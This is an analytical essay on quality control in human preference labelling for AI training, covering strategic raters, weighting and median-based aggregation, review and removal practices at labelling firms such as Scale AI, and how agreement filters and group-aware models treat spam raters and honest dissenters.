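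Suppose half the raters are reliable, the operator wants the better half of the items, and she accepts a loss of 0.1 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constant factors that the theorem doesn't specify, the formulas give 160,000 ratings per rater and about 740 for the operator. Steinhardt and colleagues think the number per rater could probably be reduced, but that the operator's number is close to the minimum. The result shows that a few trusted judgments can make up for the lack of an honest majority, but the method isn't practical for a labelling project.

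The method's guarantee covers only average quality, so slanted labels on one subject could go unnoticed. An average loss of 0.05 could consist of a loss of 0.5 on a tenth of the chosen items, all of them about landlords, and none on the rest. As with the audit, the operator would have to check the items about landlords separately. The method also defines a reliable rater as someone who ranks items roughly as the operator does. An experienced tenant who honestly ranks letters in a different order therefore counts as unreliable, and the method may discard her ratings along with the dishonest ones. Finally, the method assumes that reliable raters make independent mistakes, which is false if a confident tone misleads all of them.

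A rater who slants her labels has more influence if she labels a large share of the data. In Anthropic's early work, about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima, 2023) reduced the influence of prolific workers by dividing each answer's weight by the estimated probability that the worker would answer that item. In two of the paper's four datasets, workers who answered more items tended to be less accurate, and some of the busiest did no better than chance. On one of these datasets, with two labels per item, the correction raised the accuracy of majority voting from 77% to 81%.

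Ueda and colleagues report that their methods also remained effective when they added artificial colluding workers to the data, but this test does not show how real colluders behave. In their simulations, the correction made results worse when the busiest workers were also the most accurate. A developer usually cannot tell whether this is true of its own workers unless it knows the right answers.

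### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed letting raters earn influence over time. Each rater states a probability that one answer is better than the other, and the system combines these probabilities using a weight for each rater. It later learns which answer people really preferred, then updates each weight:

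new weight = old weight × (1 − s × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the rater's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, and s sets how quickly weights change.

When the error is squared, a rater who wants a high weight does best by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that people will prefer draft A. If she says 60%, her expected squared error is 0.24. Saying 80% raises it to 0.28, and saying 100% raises it to 0.40.

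Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, a rater receives a weight of 1 if her stated probability is within 0.2 of the outcome (0 or 1), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 60% can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60% and 0.6 if she reports 80%.

Hao and Duan prove that, with the squared-error rule, the combined judgment gradually becomes nearly as accurate as the best rater. The extra squared error per comparison, averaged over T rounds with N raters, is at most 3 × √(ln N / (2T)). With five raters and 100 weekly rounds, this limit is 0.27. That is a weak guarantee, because ignoring the raters and always answering 50% would give a squared error of only 0.25. After 10,000 rounds the limit falls to 0.027. The actual extra error may be much smaller than the limit, and in the 2024 simulations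 the more accurate raters' weights did rise within 100 rounds. But the researchers generated those simulated raters' preferences at random.

The proof of honesty assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. The slanting rater wants weight to influence what the assistant says about landlords, and she may accept losing some of it. Suppose she reports honestly on nine tenths of her work, but on landlord letters she reports a 0% chance that draft A will be preferred when she believes the chance is 60%. Her expected squared error on these letters is 0.60 instead of 0.24. Her average over all subjects rises only from 0.24 to 0.276. With five raters and Hao and Duan's choice of s for 100 rounds, she would end with about 64% of the weight of an equally well-informed honest rater. If the system kept a separate weight for each subject, her weight on landlord letters would fall to about 1% of the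 honest rater's.

Weights for separate subjects would be a strong defence if the system could find out which letter was better. In the 2024 paper, it learns this from customers' experience. The 2026 paper deals with questions that have a factual answer, such as whether a road was congested, which the platform can later check against road sensors. Hao and Duan note that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such way to verify answers. If a developer used customers' average preference instead, the experienced tenant's honest opinion would count as an error, and her weight would fall just as the slanting rater's does.

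If a system has no outcome to check labels against, it might estimate the right answers from the labels themselves, as MACE does. Hao and Duan proved that under a related family of methods, strategic raters can gain more weight for their labels by siding with the majority.

### What it costs to make honesty the best strategy

Kleine Buening and colleagues instead model a strategic rater who cares about how the finished system behaves. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a system she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters do. Such a method would deter a rater from slanting her labels without detecting her, because she could not expect to gain from it.

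With k raters, any strategyproof method will provably, in the worst case, produce a system that gives the raters at most 1/k of the average satisfaction they could have had. For 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, that limit is 2.5%.

The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose ten raters are choosing between two assistants, and the rule always follows Ann. Ann values the first assistant at 1 and the second at 0.99, while the other nine value the first at 0 and the second at 1. The rule picks the first assistant, for a total satisfaction of 1, although the second would have given 9.99. A rule that always chooses between the same two options does equally badly if everyone wants a third.

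Preferences are rarely this unfavourable, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a method can do much better under extra assumptions. They assume that each rater's preferences depend on a known list of features, such as politeness or length, and that she gives each feature a fixed weight. The developer estimates these weights from the rater's comparisons and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the system that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

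Using the median of raters' scores gives them little reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters give bluntness an importance of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If the fourth rater claims 100 instead of 5, the average rises from 4 to 23, but the median stays at 4. She could move the median only by claiming a value below 4, and that would make the system less blunt than she wants.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer estimates each rater's values from a limited number of labels. A rater's possible gain from misreporting shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per rater, so cutting it to a tenth requires 100 times as many comparisons. The system also comes close to the best possible one only with many raters and many comparisons from each. The bound on its shortfall includes a term proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of raters. Keeping that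 term constant while doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

The developer must also be able to adjust each feature independently. This is doubtful for letters to landlords, because a blunter letter is usually also shorter and less polite. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method or its assumptions on real raters.

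Whether a median encourages honesty also depends on what raters want. Hao and Duan (2024) analysed a system that uses the median rater's stated probability, and found that it does not produce honest reports. Their raters want the system to select their own report, so they all move towards the same number, which may be nobody's real opinion. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' analysis, raters care only about the trained system and gain little by matching each other's reports. The slanting rater, who wants assistants to side with tenants, is closer to these raters than to Hao and Duan's.

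A developer who uses the median does not need to work out who is honest. The slanting rater and the experienced tenant both keep their jobs, and neither can move the result far with an extreme rating, whether or not it is sincere. But if most raters have never had to recover a deposit, the median will barely reflect what the experienced tenant knows about recovering one.

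## Do review and removal work in commercial labelling?

Labelling firms try to work out who is honest, and they threaten to remove raters whose work reviewers judge to be poor. This threat deters misreporting only if raters expect the firm to remove people who misreport rather than honest raters.

### From a sampled label to a removal

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, describe how a well-run project handles review. After raters finish a batch of items, experts, managers or other raters inspect some or all of it and mark the errors. If there are too many errors, the manager can return the batch for correction, pass the hard items to more experienced raters, clarify the instructions or retrain people. Where raters label the same item differently, the project takes the majority's label or asks an expert to choose,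 and an additional rater can break a tie. The project removes raters who repeatedly deliver poor work and has their labels redone. Klie and colleagues think it should still pay these raters for finished work unless it has compelling evidence of serious fraud.

Warnings before removal protect honest raters from bad luck. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 of the 1,000 labels a rater produces each week, and the rater fails if the reviewer agrees with fewer than 30. Someone who flips a coin fails in 90% of weeks. A careful rater who agrees with the reviewer 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's raters did with each other, fails in about 2% of weeks, but is more likely than not to fail at least once in 50 weeks. If the firm warns raters after one failure and removes them only after two in a row, her risk of removal in that period is below 2%, and the firm still removes 97% of coin-flippers within four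 weeks.

The second chance is less helpful to a careful rater who fails because she and the reviewer disagree every week about the same kind of letter.

### What a reviewer adds to a label

When there are only two options and a reviewer replaces every label she disagrees with, the firm pays two people but keeps only the reviewer's judgment on each item she checks. This improves the labels only if she judges better than the rater. For example, she improves a label if she looks up the housing law cited in the courteous letter to the landlord and finds that it does not exist, but not if she merely likes courtesy more than the rater does.

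On factual questions, sending disputed items to a third person works better than letting the reviewer replace the rater's label. If each person is right 80% of the time and they make independent mistakes, replacing the label leaves accuracy at 80%. Asking a third person whenever the first two disagree raises it to about 90%, and the firm needs that third judgment on only 32% of items. On matters of taste, the third vote shows only which opinion has more support.

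This assumes that reviewers read what they check. A reviewer paid by volume can save time by approving labels unread, just as a rater can by clicking at random. If she approves half of them unread, she will seem to agree with the coin-flipper 75% of the time. The coin-flipper's chance of failing the weekly check above then falls from 90% to under 1%. Careful raters almost never fail either, so the firm's records look excellent. To detect the problem, the firm would have to slip labels it knows are wrong into the reviewer's queue.

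Scoring reviewers on agreement gives them a reason to reject an unusual label they think is right if they expect their colleagues to reject it. In 2022, Anthropic found that its raters were poor reviewers of each other's conversations.

Some commercial raters also review other people's work. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem. Half of the tasks he received were reviews, which paid $25 an hour, while writing problems was advertised at $50. Bonuses can reward rushing even under hourly pay. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, a researcher who interviewed Outlier workers said the platform had offered $100 to $200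 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked for 12 of those hours would have 3.6 minutes per task. A bonus like that would encourage reviewers to hurry as much as it would raters.

Reviewers can also apply different standards. Klie and colleagues describe TACRED, a dataset in which people labelled the relations that sentences express. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that about 6.7% of the labels were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Klie and colleagues use the case to argue for larger samples, but chance would normally shift an estimate from a random sample of 300 by only about three percentage points. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, the two groups must have differed in what they counted as an error or how many errors they noticed.

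### What the makers of datasets report

Klie and colleagues also examined how often researchers use these checks. They collected 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading conferences. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the text.

| Check | Papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 52% |
| Estimated error rate | 18% |
| Removal of raters | 13% |
| Gold items | 9% |
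| Feedback to raters | 8% |

Among the papers where several labels might need combining, 34% reported a majority vote and 14% had someone choose the final labels by hand. In 46%, the method was unclear or missing.

A paper may not report every check its authors carried out, so actual use could be higher. But Klie and colleagues think their sample makes the field look better than it is, because it consists of fairly popular datasets from selective conferences. One person classified all the papers, though he went over them several times. The bigger limitation for judging deterrence is that counting the papers that removed raters does not show whether they removed the right ones. Klie and colleagues note that few studies have thoroughly examined how any of these methods affects quality.

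AI developers' descriptions of their quality control can be very general. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta collected preferences in six rounds and assessed them through a "quality analysis and human evaluation process". Meta used the results to refine its prompts and give raters feedback. It says it collected the preferences in a similar way to those for its previous model, Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that prospective raters had to match Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions in one test. Readers cannot tell from the Llama 3 description how often reviewers overturned a label, or whether the overturned labels were careless.

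### How raters respond to rejection

On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the person who posts a task can reject the finished work. The worker then loses the pay and her approval rate falls, which can shut her out of future tasks. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed American MTurk workers and analysed about 150 usable responses.

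About 40% of the workers said that a client's record of approving work affects how much effort they make, and 36% said it affects whether they start a task. Rejection therefore changes behaviour, partly by leading workers to avoid strict clients. A client who rejects a lot of work may drive away careful workers as well as careless ones.

Checks on speed seem to work badly. When a task had a minimum response time, 41.5% of workers said they filled the extra time with other things. One worker on Reddit described finishing a survey that threatened to reject fast answers, then making lunch and reading text messages before submitting it. A rater can also pass attention checks without reading anything by handing her work to an AI tool.

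Speed checks may also punish honest workers. In the survey, 22.4% said that a client had unfairly rejected their work for being too fast. This figure counts everyone who remembers at least one such rejection in their whole time on the platform, and some of them may have rushed, so it is not a false alarm rate. Huang and colleagues recommend against rejecting work for its speed unless no human could have done it that fast.

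Mistaken rejections hurt newcomers most. If clients wrongly reject 1% of a careful worker's tasks, and other clients hire only people with an approval rate of at least 98%, she has an 8% chance of falling below that cutoff after 100 tasks. After 1,000 tasks, the chance is under 0.2%, because her approval rate is likely to be closer to 99%. But a newcomer who falls below the cutoff may not get enough work to reach 1,000 tasks.

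Screening workers by approval rate also lets many bad ones through. Huang and colleagues accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 97% and 100 completed tasks, yet they discarded 59 of 207 responses as spam or incomplete. They deliberately set a lower bar than most researchers do, so a stricter one might have excluded some of these people. They found that spam was easiest to spot in written answers, and that the same respondents might have passed unnoticed on rating tasks, such as choosing between two drafts.

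### Spam at Scale AI

Journalists have reported more about Scale AI than about most of its competitors. The company sells training data to AI developers and runs the platforms Outlier and Remotasks. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* reports on an investigation into Scale's work for Google that the magazine *Inc.* published in 2025.

According to internal documents that *Inc.* obtained, contributors flooded Scale's "Bulba Experts" project, which was supposed to employ specialists, with gibberish and incorrect information between March 2023 and April 2024. Former workers told the magazine that Scale paid many spam raters because it could not catch them all, and that some came back after being caught. One who had managed a review queue said that Scale once assigned 800 spammers to the team and that there were too few people to track them down. Scale replied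 that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

The workers and the company could both be right. If Scale paid for spam and deleted it before delivery, Google received clean data and the spam raters kept their money. Such a filter protects the customer but doesn't deter raters, who respond to what happens to their pay and accounts. A firm could therefore deliver good data for years while raters could still profit from clicking at random.

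Removal is also a weaker threat to raters who can easily start again under another name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in accounts for labelling platforms, which may let banned raters do this. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies identities, promptly investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. An American student who worked for Outlier said the platform had begun banning far more people.

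*Inc.* also found memos and guidelines that called for turning away or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Such a policy treats honest and dishonest raters within a country the same way, so it doesn't deter misreporting. A country-wide ban might still raise the average quality of the data if a large share of spam came from that country, but it would also exclude every careful rater there.

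### Mistaken removals and appeals

Scale's own records show that its checks led it to ban some workers by mistake. In 2025 *Business Insider* reviewed thousands of pages across 85 Scale documents that anyone with a link could open. The documents covered in TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* include a list of workers whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The list isn't enough to work out how common these mistakes were, because that also requires the number of honest raters Scale checked, and the list leaves out mistakes that nobody discovered.

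A rater who wants to contest a removal has few formal rights. Outlier's terms let it delay or suspend pay during an investigation, and close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada. Posada found the same wording in Remotasks' terms from 2021. The terms don't show how often the company uses these powers.

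Raters can also lose their accounts for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, and Scale attributed the closures to stronger security protocols. The company said it had given three weeks' notice, but Infobae, citing Posada's essay, reports that it later conceded that workers in Kenya never received the notices. A rater who sees careful colleagues suddenly lose their accounts has less reason to think that careful work will protect her own.

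The Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that Scale abruptly removed workers from its internal chat after they questioned their pay. If that is true, they lost a place where they could have queried a decision. Scale and the other defendants have since agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle workers' claims over wages and expenses, but they deny breaking the law, and the settlement does not establish whether the allegation about the chat was true. As of 17 November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on final approval, according to Infobae.

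In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale in four European countries, alleging that up to 19 trackers on Outlier recorded workers' activity, including keystrokes and mouse movements. Reuters reported that four workers had asked for copies of their data and that, according to the complaints, none received an answer. Without such records, a rater would find it hard to show that the firm was wrong to close her account for suspicious behaviour. In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company called the claims unfounded and said that it uses standard tools, with workers' consent, to verify identities and prevent fraud. Activity logs could help catch a rater who never scrolls down to the second answer, but they cannot show whether a rater who read both answers reported her real opinion.

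### Time limits that penalise careful reading

Some firms reportedly cut pay when a task takes too long. A worker interviewed in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) said that a client sharply reduced the time for each task and that she and her colleagues were not paid for tasks that ran over. According to the Los Angeles Times, a lawsuit against Surge AI, a competitor of Scale, alleges that near-impossible time limits led to cuts in raters' pay. Surge did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

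If these accounts are accurate, the time limits weakened deterrence. A tight limit flags honest raters more often than dishonest ones, because a rater who looks up a housing law may run out of time and one who clicks at random will not. A larger penalty for missing the limit then makes careless work more attractive. To deter misreporting, the firm would need other checks strong enough to outweigh this effect.

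### The figures that are missing

Checks at a large firm have missed some spam raters and removed some honest ones, as any check applied to enough people will. In a job notice titled *Product Manager, Trust & Safety*, Scale AI says it has more than 500,000 contributors. It is seeking someone to move its work on fraud away from "a reactive, fire-fighting posture" while keeping the platform fair to legitimate contributors.

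The news reports settle little, as an example shows. Suppose there are 500,000 raters, of whom 5% (a figure chosen only for illustration) are spam raters, and a check that detects 90% of spam raters.

| False alarm rate | Spam raters removed | Spam raters missed | Honest raters removed | Honest share of those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,500 | 2,500 | 4,750 | 17% |
| 5% | 22,500 | 2,500 | 23,750 | 51% |

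In both cases, reporters could find thousands of spam raters still at work and thousands of honest people who had lost their accounts, even though most removals are correct in the first case and mistaken in the second.

No labelling firm is known to publish the figures that would separate these cases, including how many raters it removes and why, how many appeal, and how many get their accounts back. Even a low rate of successful appeals would be hard to interpret, because raters who don't know what they did wrong may not appeal. Firms also don't publish how often reviewers overturn labels or how often a second reviewer agrees with the first.

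A firm could estimate its error rates by having new reviewers check the work of random samples of removed and retained raters, without knowing which raters were removed. The new reviewers could often tell spammers from raters who had done the task, but they would face the same difficulty as the first reviewer with a rater who reads every letter and favours the tenant.

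## Whom do agreement filters remove, and can dissent be told from bad work?

Datasets often lack the labels of raters whom researchers removed, so outsiders can seldom check whether those raters had done bad work. For *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig and colleagues found two datasets that still contained the labels of suspected spam raters. They applied three filters, based on MACE, CrowdTruth and Cohen's kappa, to both datasets and checked which raters each filter removed.

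### Two datasets that kept their spam raters

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 raters in the United States each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In these conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into a harmful answer. Raters answered 16 questions about each conversation, on matters such as harm, bias and misinformation, and a yes to any question counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe. The researchers marked 19 raters as unreliable, for example because they had worked suspiciously fast or given every conversation the same label.

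The other dataset is Huang and colleagues' survey of Mechanical Turk workers. Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of its questions, which asked for workers' own opinions on a seven-point scale. Of the 207 respondents, 40 were labelled as spam. Huang and colleagues based this label on what people wrote in compulsory text boxes, so it does not depend on how closely a worker agreed with the others.

Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by each filter's score and removed the lowest scorers a few at a time. They measured how many raters the filter had classified correctly, how varied the remaining labels were, and how far each item's average label had moved from the average among genuine raters. "Genuine" means only that nobody had marked the rater as spam.

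### What happened as the filters removed more people

Most raters in both datasets are genuine, so a filter that removes nobody classes 85% of raters correctly in DICES and 81% in the MTurk survey. Removing a spam rater raises this accuracy, and removing a genuine rater lowers it by the same amount. A filter is therefore more accurate than no filter only if more than half of the raters it removes are spam raters.

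No filter achieved this on the MTurk survey at any cutoff. Even a researcher who knew there were exactly 40 spam raters and removed the 40 lowest scorers would have lost at least 20 genuine raters and kept at least 20 spam raters.

On DICES, MACE and kappa did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than about 10% of raters. They did best at 2% to 4%, which is only three to five people. Removing five spam raters would raise the share of raters classed correctly from 85% to 89%, but leave 14 of the 19 spam raters in the pool. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

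Counting both mistakes equally may understate how useful the filters are. A developer might gladly lose a genuine rater for each spam rater removed, especially if replacements are easy to find. If 40% of the people a filter removed from the MTurk survey were spam raters, it would be twice as good at finding them as random selection, but it would still lower the share of raters classed correctly because most of the people it removed would be genuine.

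The effect on the labels does not depend on how a developer weighs the two mistakes. In the MTurk survey, the average labels hardly moved away from those of genuine raters while the filters removed fewer than 5% of people, but moved steadily further away as the filters removed more. In DICES, CrowdTruth distorted the averages fastest. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to preserve a range of opinion should remove fewer than 5% of raters this way.

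Suppose that 26 of the 104 genuine raters in DICES (25%) call a conversation unsafe. If a filter removes ten of those 26 and nobody else, only 17% of the remaining raters call it unsafe. The developer would underestimate how many people object to the conversation, even though every label in the data is sincere.

As the filters removed more people, the labels on each item also became less varied. This happened most quickly under CrowdTruth, although its makers designed it to respect disagreement. Less variety is not always a bad sign, since removing people who click at random also reduces variety, but here the average labels also moved away from those of genuine raters.

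### Random and uniform spam

To learn why the filters missed so many spam raters, Fleisig and colleagues simulated two kinds. Random spam raters picked answers by chance, and uniform ones always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

| Simulated spam raters | DICES-350 | MTurk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | All three filters beat removing nobody | All three filters beat removing nobody |
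| Always give the most common answer | Only MACE beats removing nobody, and it makes no mistakes | No filter beats removing nobody |

Random answers are easy to catch because they don't match other raters' well, but someone who gives the same answer every time can agree with many colleagues. About 60% of ratings in DICES were "safe", so a rater who always answers "safe" without reading anything agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 60% of the time and gets a respectable CrowdTruth score.

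Kappa's failure on uniform spam is more surprising, because a rater who never varies his answer has a kappa of 0 with any colleague who does. Kappa may have failed because the simulated raters all gave the same answer and so agreed perfectly with one another. On the real DICES data, kappa did about as well as MACE.

MACE can model a rater's habit of answering "safe", which explains its perfect result on DICES. It failed on the MTurk survey because the same answer was the most common one for most questions. MACE treated that answer as correct, so it estimated that raters who always gave it were highly competent.

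The real spam raters were seldom random. Fleisig and colleagues measured how varied each rater's answers were by their entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of her answers in each category. A rater who always answers "safe" has an entropy of 0, and one who chooses "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" equally often has an entropy of 1.6. A rater whose answers follow the overall mix in DICES (about 61% safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure) has an entropy of 1.2. Most spam raters had ordinary entropies and ordinary scores, so their labels did not distinguish them from other raters. Those who did stand out mostly had very low entropy, meaning their answers were too uniform.

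Part of this finding may come from how Aroyo and colleagues identified spam raters. They looked for people who had given every conversation the same label, so some of the raters they marked were bound to have an entropy of 0. The pattern was also clearest in DICES. In the MTurk survey, where the spam labels came from written answers, a person could write nonsense and still give her real opinions on the scales. Some of the 40 may have looked genuine on the scale questions because they answered them honestly.

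The experiment also covers only two datasets. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22, but most lacked spam labels, no longer included the spam raters' data, or had only one rater removed. The unusable datasets included MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which are among the closest to the preference data that AI developers use.

The results might differ when raters compare two answers. If the software shuffles the order, a rater who always picks the right-hand answer will choose the better one about half the time, as a random clicker does. The filters might catch this rater more easily than they caught someone who always answered "safe". But careful raters also agree less when the two answers are close in quality, which would make them harder to tell from raters who always pick one side or click at random.

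Fleisig and colleagues recommend considering other evidence alongside the labels, such as how long raters took and how well they did on test questions with clear answers. They note that genuine raters sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons, so these checks should allow for some failures too.

### Which groups lost raters

A filter can change whose opinions the data contain even if it uses no information about who the raters are. DICES allows a small test of this, because Aroyo and colleagues recruited raters from several ethnic and age groups and published the make-up of the pool before and after they removed 19 raters.

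| Group | Raters | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
| Generation Z | 56 | 7 | 13% |
| Millennial | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Generation X and older | 31 | 4 | 13% |

Men were almost three times as likely as women to be removed. If removal were unrelated to gender, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but the table compares raters on three characteristics, and each extra comparison makes it more likely that at least one large gap will appear by chance. Black and White raters were removed at about the same rate.

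Unequal removal does not show that the checks were unfair, because more of the men may have rushed. To find out, the researchers would need evidence of who had worked carefully that did not come from the checks. Aroyo and colleagues also relied on speed and repeated answers rather than attention checks, so their figures do not show whether attention checks exclude some groups more than others.

The removals changed the pool only slightly, from 50% men to 45%. If men and women differed by ten percentage points in how often they called a conversation unsafe, this change would move the overall rate by less than half a percentage point. The bias could be larger if one group's views on a subject were very different, or if a check removed most of a small group.

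A filter's effect also depends on whom it compares raters with. Safety experts labelled the same 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In nearly all of these disagreements, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe. A rater who always matched the majority would have a perfect agreement score. But if she were tested on ten of these 350 conversations, with the experts' labels as the answer key and a pass mark of seven, she would fail 46% of the time. A stricter rater could pass that test easily and still have a low agreement score.

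### A separate right answer for each group

MACE treats a dissenter as a part-time spam rater because it assumes that every item has one true answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) instead gives each group of raters its own true answer. It otherwise keeps MACE's formula, so on each item a rater either gives her group's answer or spams. The developer must specify each rater's group, and the program estimates the rest from the labels, as MACE does.

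MACE gave a competence of 0.625 to the dissenter who called 30 of the majority's 80 "safe" replies unsafe. If she belongs to a group of eight raters who all apply her stricter standard, NUTMEG can estimate that the group's answer on those 30 replies is "unsafe" and give her a competence near 1. If the other seven side with the majority, NUTMEG will score her much as MACE did. The method therefore protects dissenters only when their group shares their view.

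Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of whom belonged to a minority. Each of the 500 items received five labels, and every rater spammed some of the time. If the two groups hold opposite views on 40% of items, a method that gives each item only the majority's answer will be wrong about the minority on that 40%. As expected, five older methods, including MACE and a simple majority vote, became less accurate for the minority as disagreement grew. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers, and its accuracy for the minority fell by only about 4% when the spam rate rose from zero to 25%.

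NUTMEG was also better at judging individual raters. Its competence scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the simulated raters' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE, and were about equally accurate for both groups. But when the groups almost never disagreed, NUTMEG found disagreements that did not exist, because a few spam labels could look like a minority view.

These simulations suit NUTMEG because everyone in a group shares the same opinion on every item, as the model assumes. The simulated spam is also random, the kind that every filter in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment caught. Like MACE, NUTMEG can learn a rater's habits, but it would probably have the same trouble with someone who gives the same answer every time, if that answer is the most common one on nearly every item.

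NUTMEG works poorly when few people from the minority see each item. If a fifth of raters belong to the minority and each item gets five labels, 33% of items have no minority label and another 41% have only one. Where there is none, NUTMEG can estimate the minority's answer from its answers to other items on which the majority answered the same way, but this is a guess about the views of people who never saw the item. A single label is little better as evidence, because it may be spam.

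In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and raters spammed 10% of the time. With five labels per item, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a minority that made up 30% of raters. Assigning the minority the majority's answers would have been about 80% accurate. NUTMEG would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach 92% for a minority of 10%. Ivey and colleagues suggest having enough raters from each group label each item, rather than collecting more labels from everyone. A developer with one label per comparison, as OpenAI mostly had for InstructGPT, could not use the method.

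The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group. When Huang and colleagues asked MTurk workers which personal questions they answered untruthfully, 52% named age, 42% gender and 32% education. These workers may not lie in every survey, but even rare lies matter when a group is small. If 20% of raters belong to a minority, and one person in ten in each group claims to belong to the other, 31% of those listed in the minority will belong to the majority.

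Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping raters by how they label instead, but did not test this. It would avoid asking raters personal questions, but it could put everyone who always clicks "safe" into one group. The model would then treat "safe" as that group's honest answer every time and rate its members as fully competent. Raters who had agreed to slant their labels in the same direction could benefit too.

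Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how each demographic group would rate a text, using labels from people who had given their age, gender, race and education. They then tested the predictions against ratings from people whose labels they had not used in training. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels did better than those trained on majority labels, MACE's labels or the raw labels. For offensiveness, the choice of labels made no significant difference. The researchers attribute this to people disagreeing about offensiveness for reasons unrelated to these groups, such as whether swearing in an encouraging message is offensive.

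### Asking raters for their reasons

A rater's explanation may reveal a mistake that can't be seen from her label alone. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four trained raters read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence made the second true, made it false, or did neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

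According to one text, a newspaper might charge as little as five or six cents per preprint. Raters judged the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two noticed that the text gave only a minimum price, so the claim could be true or false. Another marked it false because the text mentioned cents, not dollars. She rejected her own explanation when she saw it again, though two of her colleagues accepted it.

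Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label on an item as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation. By this standard, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. The 749 valid labels averaged 1.5 per item, so much of the disagreement remained after the raters had taken back their mistakes, although their agreement (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50.

In these data, a developer who deleted the 100 labels with the least support among the four raters would remove 42 errors and 58 labels that someone still stood by. At least 47 of those 58 belonged to items with more than one valid label. When the researchers instead used votes from 100 crowd workers to pick the 100 least popular labels, only 35 were errors.

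Other raters who had read the explanations did only slightly better. Of the 100 labels they approved least often, 47 were errors. A reviewer who reads a rater's reasons may therefore still mistake a valid minority reading for an error, or accept a mistake that the rater herself would take back. Of the 100 labels that GPT-4 rated lowest using the same explanations, 46 were errors. Current AI models are much more capable, so this result may be a poor guide to how well they could do.

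This standard of error also has weaknesses. A rater may keep defending a mistake, or drop a sound view after reading three colleagues who disagree. The raters here were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, and none had an account that depended on their scores. A commercial rater who expected to lose pay for every label she took back would have a reason to approve all of them. A rater who deliberately slants her labels could write a plausible explanation and stand by it later.

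Written reasons no longer guarantee that a person did the thinking. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), cited by Huang and colleagues, estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used AI models to complete a summarising task.

Explanations also take time. The four raters each spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, which comes to about 20 minutes per item for all four combined. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, and at that rate, the same number of items would take almost 11,000 hours. A developer could save most of that time by asking for explanations only on a sample, or only when a rater's score is low enough to put her job at risk.

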